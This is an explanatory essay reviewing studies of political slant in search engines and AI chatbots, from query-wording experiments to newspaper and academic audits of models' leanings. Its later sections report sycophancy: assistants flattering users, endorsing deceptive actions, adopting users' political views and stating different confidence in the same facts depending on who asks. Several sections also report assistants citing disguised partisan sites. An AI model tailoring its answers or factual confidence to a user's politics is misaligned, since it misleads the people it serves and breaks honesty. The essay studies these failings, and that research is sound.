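Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search affects beliefs by randomly assigning people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the difference between the two groups' beliefs ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. When people were given different phrases about caffeine but shown the same balanced results, the difference disappeared, so the effect came from what Google returned rather than from the phrase itself.

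ChatGPT 3.5 produced a similar pattern. People who read its replies to opposite phrases ended up about half a standard deviation apart on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. That gap is about the same as Google's for petrol prices, larger for crime and much smaller for nuclear energy. The replies explicitly acknowledged the other side, so a caveat at the end of a one-sided answer is apparently not enough to prevent the gap.

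People in these experiments received a slanted phrase that most would not have chosen. When 751 participants searched for information on caffeine, half used their own words and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". The link between earlier and later beliefs was only slightly weaker in the second group, with a coefficient of 0.55 compared with 0.64 in the first. Narrow wording explains a small part of why people's beliefs persisted after they searched.

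Biased searching can weaken a false belief, and what people find seems to matter at least as much as what they hoped to find. In an experiment in *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, searching online reduced belief in a piece of misinformation on average, and did so most among people who were inclined to believe it and had been told to look for confirmation. Searching also made participants colder towards South Korea and Japan's Korean minority. However, *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people who searched to check news stories became more likely to believe both false and true ones. In its first study, the increase was 5.7 percentage points for false stories and 7.2 for true ones.

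Searchers also differ in how they respond to information that contradicts their beliefs. In *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior*, researchers gave some participants a negative belief before they looked up health information. Those with low scores for online health literacy then opened fewer pages that contradicted the belief and those with high scores opened more, but neither group changed its mind much.

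### Does conversation make questions more one-sided?

A person whose search for "sanctuary cities funding" reveals no opinion might tell a chatbot what they think before asking about the same topic. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested whether people do this. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the experiments are better evidence about how people talk to assistants than about how current assistants reply.

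In the first experiment, 115 Americans each looked for information on universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or cancelling student debt. Forty used a conventional search engine, 38 used a neutral assistant, and 37 used the same assistant with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and nine were neutral. Participants had to enter at least three queries and then write a short essay. Afterwards they rated two new articles, one supporting their view and one opposing it.

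Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of each person's queries that leaned towards that person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that leaned the other way. The difference averaged 1.5 percentage points with web search, 15.0 with the assistant and 16.2 with the assistant that gave links. The links made little difference because people clicked on fewer than one per session.

Participants' attitudes did not measurably change in any group, and their essays were equally one-sided across groups, but their reactions to the articles differed. On a five-point scale, people who had used an assistant agreed with the article supporting their view 1.8 to 1.9 points more than with the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points for web searchers. The gap in trust between the two articles was also wider for assistant users than for web searchers, but this difference was statistically significant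 only for the assistant with links.

The difference in queries is real but small. People asked about three and a half questions each, so 15% is roughly half a question per person. Full sentences also reveal opinions that keywords hide, and some web searchers with one-sided aims may have typed neutral words. Web searchers could also be selective when the results came up, and on average they clicked on 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. An assistant that merges everything into one answer removes that choice, which may explain why the essays came out the same.

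### Agreeing, neutral and opposing assistants

In the second experiment, Sharma and colleagues recruited 148 new people and gave each an assistant that either agreed or disagreed with the view they had stated. These assistants searched only documents that were neutral or on their assigned side, and followed instructions to favor that side. For comparison, the researchers reused the results from the 75 people who had talked to a neutral assistant in the first experiment. The table shows the averages for these groups and for the web searchers.

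| Measure | Web search (40 people) | Neutral assistant (75) | Agreeing assistant (73) | Opposing assistant (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries for own view minus queries against | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Shift towards original view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Essay sentences for own view minus sentences against | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the friendly article | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
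| Extra trust in the friendly article | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| How much more extreme the opposing article seemed | 0.53 | 1.09 | 1.63 | 1.03 |

The agreeing assistant nearly tripled the imbalance in people's questions. Some of the increase may have come from the assistant's own suggestions. One participant, apparently accepting an offer from the assistant, wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please", and asked for the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. If an assistant proposes the next question, a person's search can become biased even if the person isn't.

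Sharma and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the agreeing assistant led to significantly more polarisation than the neutral one on every measure. Apart from the queries, only agreement with the articles passed the usual test of statistical significance in that comparison. The other four measures were borderline, though they all pointed the same way after a session of about four questions.

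The opposing assistant made people's essays more balanced, but had no detectable effect on their questions, attitudes or reactions to the articles. Participants noticed that it was slanted against their views, but they did not rate the agreeing assistant as clearly more biased than the neutral one. This is a problem for any developer that relies on users to report slant, because users mainly report the slant they dislike.

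### What later studies add

For *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to discuss a topic such as immigration or vaccines with ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-4o. Only 19.1% used any of eight recommended techniques for getting better answers, such as asking the model to take on a role. The rest asked ordinary questions, some of them loaded. One person asked, "Why do you defend illegal immigration?", and another wanted convincing information about "how awful artificial sweeteners are". Another person asked ChatGPT to argue as someone against immigration would. That request is one-sided, but someone open-minded might make it too, since it can be a good way to find missing arguments.

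Sharma and colleagues' assistant looked up documents that matched the user's question. A user's assumption can also distort the searches an assistant plans for itself. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by giving models a hypothesis before they searched artificial collections that held equal evidence for a right and a wrong answer. A wrong hypothesis reduced accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models.

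The models also went wrong at different stages. With two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the wrong hypothesis mainly changed which sources the search found. Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, still found most of the opposing sources but was much less likely to open them. Anthropic's Haiku opened them but still got the answer wrong. Checking an assistant's list of sources would reveal the first two problems but not the third.

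Unlike many political questions, these had right answers, and correct hypotheses from users generally improved accuracy. A balanced collection of sources still did not guarantee a balanced search. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* also notes that the models may simply have trusted or flattered the user, which would make the problem sycophancy.

### One-sided questions to an impartial assistant

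*Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), a theoretical article, warns that a chatbot that fits its answers to the user's assumptions could act as a "digital echo chamber". A chatbot that answers each question the same way for everyone can still have a milder version of this effect. Suppose it gives accurate, equally good lists of the benefits and harms of cutting immigration, depending on which the user asks for. If supporters of cuts mostly ask for the benefits and opponents mostly ask for the harms, both groups will come away with more support for what they already believed.

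The measurements from Sharma and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. In the worst case, a slanted question brings back only material on the side it favours, while a neutral question brings back an even mixture. If *c* is the share of a person's questions that favour their own view minus the share that oppose it, then the share of agreeable material they read would be ½ + *c*/2. The neutral assistant's users had an average *c* of 15.6%, so they would read about 58% agreeable material. For the agreeing assistant's users, whose average was 42.9%, the figure would be about 71%, even if every answer were impartial. The average user of an impartial assistant would therefore still read a substantial amount of opposing material, but a person who asked only questions slanted towards their own view would read none.

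Relying on users to correct the bias does not look promising. In Leung and Urminsky's experiments, asking people to search a second time did not weaken the influence of their earlier beliefs. Asking them beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search cut the effect of a slanted search phrase by about half. Changing the answers was more practical. In the final study, 793 people asked a chatbot their own questions about ageing and mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer of similar length. The balanced answers left people with a more positive view of ageing and were rated just as useful and relevant.

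A more positive view is not necessarily more accurate, and opinions about caffeine or ageing rarely affect how people vote. Leung and Urminsky accept that broader answers may have less effect on polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds. They also found an early version of this remedy in Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, which changed the query "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing did not do this consistently, and slanted questions about caffeine still led people to different beliefs.

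Broadening every question would be a mistake too. A student who has to defend nuclear power in a debate has good reason to ask for one side, and someone who asks where Barack Obama was born just needs the answer. Leung and Urminsky use the Obama example to warn that a broader search can expose people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed.

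## Measuring the slant that every user receives

An assistant with a fixed slant can give a one-sided answer even to a neutral question. Researchers measure fixed slant in four main ways. Each method needs a neutral point, an answer or mix of answers that would count as having no slant, and researchers have chosen very different ones. In the summer of 2026, one team found the model behind ChatGPT heavily slanted, while another found it the most balanced of six models.

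| Method | What the researcher records | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | The assistant's choice among fixed answers, such as "agree" or "disagree" | The midpoint of the questionnaire's scale |
| Classifying arguments | Which side's arguments appear in a free answer | Arguments from both sides, or text that takes no side |
| Ratings by people | Whether readers think an answer leans, and which way | An average rating of "no slant" |
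| Auditing sources | Which outlets or parties the answer cites or mentions | Varies: no disguised partisan sites, equal mentions, or mentions in line with votes, polls or press coverage |

### Political questionnaires

The cheapest method borrows quizzes written for people. The researcher asks the assistant whether it agrees with a list of political statements, adds up the answers and plots the total. In an early round of tests on 14 models, described in *AI language models are rife with political biases* (2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out as the most left-wing and libertarian, and Meta's LLaMA as the most right-wing and authoritarian. A researcher in New Zealand later gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots and got mostly left-of-centre results, according to Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?*

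The midpoint of a quiz is only as neutral as its statements, so a quiz author who adds five statements about public health care and removes five about policing can move a model's score without any change in the model. Quizzes also force choices that an assistant might not make in conversation. In 2023 two Princeton computer scientists re-examined a widely reported paper on ChatGPT's "liberal bias". TechSpot reported that the paper had relied on multiple-choice questions and an outdated model that did not power ChatGPT, and that GPT-4 refused to answer 84% of the time. If a model leans left only when forced to choose, few users will see that lean.

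A single score can also hide a lot. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models available only through their makers were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download, and concluded that one left–right axis is not enough. Some slants are not on that axis. A study by Meta's Oversight Board found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones (Euronews, *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones*, 2026).

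A Danish team tested chatbots with a quiz and with something closer to what voters do. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* describes how Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families in February and March 2026. They used "candidate tests", online quizzes that match Danish voters with candidates. The quizzes placed all the models in the centre or left of it, near the Social Democratic Party and The Alternative, a green party.

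The team then built fictitious voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked the chatbots which party each should vote for. This test provides a more useful neutral baseline, because a fair adviser would recommend each party about as often as the voters' answers warrant. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never made the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice.

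All three neglected parties are right of centre, but so is Liberal Alliance, which was not neglected, so "left-leaning" describes the result poorly. The result may be partly due to the chatbots' lack of information about Danish politics. Brandl points out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language text, and the team gave them no background information on the subject. Whatever the cause, a voter who never hears of a suitable party is badly served.

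### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let readers decide what counts as slant. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The readers compared answers side by side and made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

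On 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Harrison reports that the averages for Google and DeepSeek did not differ measurably from neutral, so any slant either party saw in those companies' models must have been small.

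The team asked, for example, whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba replied that abolishing it "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated the answer left-leaning. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that an answer from Amazon's Nova model to the same question scored as fairly right-leaning. In a later run on models released by late summer 2025, also reported in the essay, Gemini was the only major model that readers did not find noticeably left-leaning. Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, got the most left-leaning ratings. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models shown.

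The most persuasive part of this evidence is that Democrats also rated the answers as left-leaning. If people perceived slant only because they disliked the other side's views, Democrats should have rated these answers as neutral or even right-leaning. But the ratings measure slant relative to American opinion in 2025, and the same answers might have scored differently in Denmark, or in America ten years earlier.

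Readers can also mistake a careful tone for balance. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers rated the answers as better and saw less slant in them, especially if they were Republicans. The new answers used words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides" more often. On the death penalty, a Google model also gave strong arguments for each position, so the change went beyond tone. However, Hall warns that an answer that seems neutral may be factually wrong, and most of the questions concerned values rather than settled facts.

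### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) reused the same team's questions for The Washington Post but classified the arguments instead of asking the public. The Post told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. An answer with both counted as balanced.

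About 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, 3% contained only right-leaning ones and 17% contained both. Gemini included both in 93% of its answers. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in the rest, while Grok gave only left-leaning arguments in 40%, only right-leaning ones in 33% and both in 27%. On Citizens United, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model wrote that the ruling should be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's presented both sides.

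These percentages come from about 30 answers per model, so a single answer moves a score by more than three points. The Post wrote that even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, but only by 12 answers to 10. The gap for OpenAI's model was 24 answers to 1, far too large to be chance. The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, tested this objection by repeating the experiment and removing the Post's instructions step by step.

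| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly mattered, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. The other instructions also had a surprisingly large effect. One told the models not to "give the essay a title". The source essay suggests that the word "essay" may have prompted them to argue for one side, though the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

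The last row excludes every question on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. For instance, the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini gave arguments for and against and scored as balanced, while a model that simply opposed conquest scored as left-leaning. Judging by the percentages, this step removed 11 of the 30 questions, and those 11 had produced 36 of GPT-5.5's 51 left-only answers. Dropping them seems right for a measure of partisan slant, because most Republicans also reject the supposedly right-leaning answer.

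GPT-5.5 still leaned left on the remaining questions. At least some preference for the left-leaning side appeared in 73% of its answers, though only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. About two thirds of its answers were left of centre overall, most of them moderately. An answer can therefore include both sides' arguments and pass the Post's test but still steer the reader towards one side. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured neither side in 81% of its answers and was centre-left in 16%.

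A weakness of these finer scores is that they came from two AI judges, one made by OpenAI and one by Anthropic. In Hall's research, models' ratings of slant often diverged from those of Americans. Hall also criticises developers for using their own models as judges in tests such as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that the models correctly identified 19% of far-left articles but only 2% of far-right ones. However, the OpenAI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the Post's labels on 178 of 180 answers, so it was reliable at the simpler task of spotting which arguments were present.

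It isn't clear whether newer models are more balanced. According to the essay, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much more even-handed than their 2024 predecessors. A commenter replied that in one ongoing series of quiz tests, the newer GPT-5.6 was the furthest left of all current models, and the old GPT-4o was one of the most moderate. Both could be right, because a quiz measures which way a model leans when it must choose, while an open answer also depends on how well the model compensates for that lean.

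### The Swedish writing tasks

A slant can also appear in text that people ask assistants to write. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, before Sweden's parliamentary election in September. They took 107 propositions, such as adopting the euro or lowering the age of criminal responsibility, mostly from popular Swedish voter guides. They combined these with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, reports and social media posts, and worded each request neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. Six models produced 148,302 responses in July and August.

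Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the texts into six categories: only for the proposition, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, only against it, and refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking these labels against human judgement.

When requests were neutral, GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok did so on only nine, and on 50 it wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour. No model wrote mostly against any proposition. When a request specified a side, the models usually complied.

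A text "for" a proposition is not necessarily left-wing or right-wing, and the models may have supported whatever the request proposed. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these propositions are politically opposed. Some of the "neutral" requests may also have invited support. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for "an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

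To look for partisan slant, the study compared each model's average position on 97 of the propositions with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The distance between a model and a party is the average of |*b* − *p*| over all 97, where *b* is the model's position on a proposition and *p* is the party's. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, though Grok was practically as close to the Moderates, a centre-right party. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

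This measure places a neutral model closer to parties that gave milder answers. The voter guides coded each party's answers as −2, −1, 1 or 2, with no zero. A perfectly balanced model has a *b* of 0 every time, so its distance from a party is the average strength of that party's answers. A party that answered half the questions strongly and half mildly would be 1.5 away, and a party with milder answers would be closer, whatever its politics. The published distances run from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats may therefore come out closest partly because they gave milder answers, and this applies most to GPT, whose texts were often neutral.

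Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) fairly summarises the averages, but a model can average out to the middle by leaning left on some issues and right on others. Grok, the exception, was clearly to the right of the rest on migration, crime and gender. It scored 1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged about zero. As in most such tests, the researchers gave the models no conversation history, so the results would not show any shift towards an individual user.

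### Why the two tests disagree about ChatGPT

The two tests don't just give different levels of balance. They also rank the models differently.

| Developer | Post: answers with both sides | Sweden: propositions with mostly neutral texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17% | 72% |
| Google | 93% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 57% | 29% |
| xAI | 27% | 8% |

Answer length accounts for some of the gap. The Swedish texts could run to several hundred words (1,024 tokens), and removing the Post's word limit alone cut GPT-5.5's left-only share from 80% to 62%. But length cannot explain the change in order, since Gemini fit both sides within the same 30-word limit.

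The tasks also differed. "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" invites a verdict, whereas a request for a report on a policy invites description. Bruinsma and colleagues were more lenient than the Post on descriptive text, which they counted as neutral even if it contained no arguments. They were stricter on text that mostly supported a proposition but mentioned an objection, which they counted as slanted and the Post could have counted as balanced.

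Measured slant depends on the country because the political centre differs from one country to another. In the Post's test, OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care and higher taxes on the wealthy, which are left-wing positions in America but closer to the middle in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues mention an earlier American study that used similar writing tasks and found that all the models leaned towards the Democrats. This suggests that writing tasks don't remove the slant by themselves.

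The two tests also used mostly different models. The Post tested GPT-5.5 and, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. The Swedish team used the 5 May version of OpenAI's chat model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.3. Only Grok was definitely the same in both tests, and it gave balanced text fairly rarely in both. The use of an older Gemini could explain why Google did worse in the Swedish test, but nobody has run both tests on the same set of models.

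The repeat of the Post's experiment without the newspaper's instructions is probably the best guide to what an American would see after asking GPT-5.5 an ordinary political question. The answer would usually give both sides and show a mild preference for the left-leaning one. Someone who asks for a very short answer is closer to the Post's conditions and would more often get only one side.

### Which sources the assistants cite

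An answer can use balanced language and still cite a slanted source. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested whether seven assistants cited "pink slime", partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. They wrote election questions based on recent stories from six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the results from the analysts' Politico article. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

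ChatGPT cited partisan news sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in seven of 24 (29.2%). The analysts chose topics that the sites had covered, so the overall figure does not show that half of all election answers rely on such sites. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

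For citations of disguised partisan sites without a warning, the right number is zero. It is harder to say what would be neutral between left and right. The assistants cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the analysts caution that the left-leaning sites published far more often. An assistant that chose pages by relevance alone would also have cited the left-leaning sites more, and its readers would still have received more disguised Democratic material than Republican.

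A month later, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported a similar test for NPR. Asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th congressional district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It belonged to a network of sites posing as local news, whose operators NPR could not identify. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Huo also reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so assistants can evidently search the same web without promoting them.

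Counting mentions of parties can reveal a slant in the other direction. In the European part of their 2024 audit, Damião and colleagues found that ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. The search engines did too, and more often than polls, past results or press coverage would predict. The evidence on the assistants was weaker, with only 128 answers, and suggested that they over-represented Greens as well. A mention gives a party attention but isn't necessarily an endorsement, since an answer may name a party to warn against it.

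Some headline figures mix slant with other faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a Forum AI study in which answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. Readers cannot tell from the 90% figure how many answers leaned towards a party, or which party they favoured.

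### Where a fixed slant comes from

On American questions, most models lean left to some degree, and researchers have proposed several explanations. Training text is an obvious candidate. The New Zealand researcher whose work Scimex described trained a model further on targeted political material and produced versions that scored consistently left, right or centre. This shows that training text can create a slant, but not that the models' original training text caused their usual lean to the left.

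Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its assistant Arya on "conservative principles", yet in the Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Developers' intentions therefore don't seem to determine an assistant's slant on their own. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their outputs, and something similar may be true of Arya.

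The LessWrong essay proposes two ways in which text could produce a left lean that nobody intended. First, models learn to rely on scientific journals, public agencies and the mainstream press, and on issues such as climate change the expert view is also the one American liberals hold. Second, models learn to avoid bigotry. The essay argues that online bigotry often appears alongside support for Donald Trump, so a model trained to avoid bigotry may also avoid ordinary conservative positions. The second explanation is plausible but so far only a hypothesis.

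The evidence on raters is more indirect. Developers use raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers during post-training. The same essay cites Fulay and colleagues (2024), who trained reward models to prefer true statements and found that the models still tended to lean modestly left. Some slant could therefore enter at this stage even if every rater tried to reward only the truth. Outsiders can't easily tell whether raters' own politics add to it. Raters could also push answers towards the centre, since Hall's readers in all political groups rated unslanted answers highest.

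There is stronger evidence that developers' choices matter, whether or not the developers mean to take a side. Researchers at Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre concluded that a model's stance "often reflects the worldview of its creators", according to SEC Newgate's *How does your AI assistant vote*. Grok's answers on migration and gender in Sweden fit this pattern. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, connects them to Musk saying he wanted a model closer to his own views. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* found that Grok was also the only one of seven chatbots to change noticeably as politics shifted in Washington, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI companies in general adjust their models to please whoever is in power.

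None of this shows that companies deliberately make their models lean left, and the New Zealand researcher warns against drawing that conclusion from quiz scores. The LessWrong essay suggests that the lean comes from blind spots. Staff at the leading companies are more liberal than the American public, so some answers that look moderate to them will look left-wing to others. Companies also sell the same model worldwide, and a position that is moderate in London or Toronto may count as left-wing in Houston.

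Part of a model's measured slant may come from changes in the parties' own positions. The essay points out that many Republicans proudly cited the evidence against tariffs before Trump's party embraced tariffs. A model that has criticised tariffs all along would therefore seem to have moved left. Likewise, a model would seem to have moved right if Democrats abandoned a position it still defended.

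Developers can evidently reduce the slant, whatever its original cause. A single instruction to be neutral made a difference that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's readers noticed. Under the same word limit as GPT-5.5, Gemini gave both sides in almost every answer, including when asked whether to invade other countries for their resources.

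## Answers that lean towards the user's own views

Most tests for a fixed slant give the assistant no information about the person asking. Real users reveal their views, as Johnson did when he told ChatGPT that he was on the left on one issue. An assistant that leans towards whatever view it detects can look balanced across all its users while giving each of them a one-sided answer.

### How training can reward agreement

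This slant most likely comes from raters' preference for agreement. The reward model learns this preference from their choices, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to agree. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found such a preference in Anthropic's rating data.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. In the usual method, the chance that raters prefer one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' scores. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*) and rescales the results to add up to one, where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores.

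Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model would agree 40% of the time and correct the user 60% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, it scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than the correction. After training, the model will agree 65% of the time with *β* = 5 and 83% with *β* = 10. If raters instead prefer the correction in 55% of comparisons, agreement falls to 20% with *β* = 5 and 8% with *β* = 10.

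The effect is small when the model almost never agreed beforehand. A model that accepted a false claim 0.1% of the time would still do so less than 1% of the time at *β* = 10. Political questions are probably more affected than questions about capital cities, because the training text contains plenty of support for more than one answer. But Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, and many political opinions are neither true nor false, so we can't use their theorem to judge when agreeing with such an opinion is a fault.

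In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour.

Some headline figures exaggerate the problem. Fanous and colleagues reported sycophancy in 58% of exchanges about mathematics and medicine, but that figure includes cases where the model gave way to a user who was right (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). Models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases (Batista and Griffiths, 2026, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*).

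### Stated, remembered and inferred views

The simplest way to reveal a view is to state it. A user who writes "I think cutting immigration would lower rents" invites agreement more than one who asks "Would cutting immigration lower rents?" Fortune (2026) describes a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which chatbots were less sycophantic when they first turned the user's statement into a question.

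An assistant with a memory may lean towards a user's views even when the user hasn't stated them in the conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then generated new answers with and without this history. When models received a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the user, they became more likely to side with the user in personal advice. The increase was 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

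The students rated how well political explanations from two of the models reflected their own views. The history affected the ratings only when the model could infer those views, which GPT-4.1 Mini did at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students and Claude for 45%. In those cases, the ratings rose by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The effect was modest and the group small, but the effect could grow as assistants learn more about their users.

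Assistants can also infer a person's politics on one issue from their opinions on another. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested this by stating typical Republican opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccines to one ChatGPT account and typical Democratic opinions to another, without naming a party. Each account was then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The Republican account got more answers about the economy and local concerns, and the Democratic account got more about democracy and global concerns. A third account, with no stated opinions, got answers closer to the Democratic account's, which fits the fixed left lean that other researchers have measured. The study tested only GPT-4o, and with only three accounts, some of the differences may be due to chance.

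*AI Pandering* (2026) tested longer conversations. Language models played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, again without stating their ideology. The assistants moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations and recommended different news sources to different sides. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts, which is the most worrying result because the evidence for a fact doesn't depend on who asks about it.

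### The UNICAMP study of 21 models

The broadest test of stated political identity comes from the University of Campinas (UNICAMP) in Brazil. For *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) used language models to help write 56 pairs of opposing political statements, eight on each of seven topics. Three other models had to agree on which statement in each pair was left-wing and which right-wing.

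The team asked 21 models how strongly they agreed with each statement, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In one condition the system prompt was empty, in another it described the user as being on the political left, and in the third it described the user as being on the political right.

For each condition, the researchers subtracted the model's score on the left-wing statement from its score on the right-wing one and averaged the result over all the pairs. This gives a position from −4 (furthest left) to +4 (furthest right). The "chameleon index" adds up the model's two shifts from its starting position:

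chameleon index = |position with left-wing user − position with no context| + |position with right-wing user − position with no context|

For example, a model that starts at −0.5 and moves to −1.5 for a left-wing user and +1.5 for a right-wing user has an index of 1 + 2 = 3. The maximum is 8.

All 21 models shifted towards the user, and most moved from the left of the scale to the right when the user was right-wing. The shifts were often larger than the differences between models in the empty condition. A ranking of assistants by fixed slant may therefore be a poor predictor of what a user with known politics will read.

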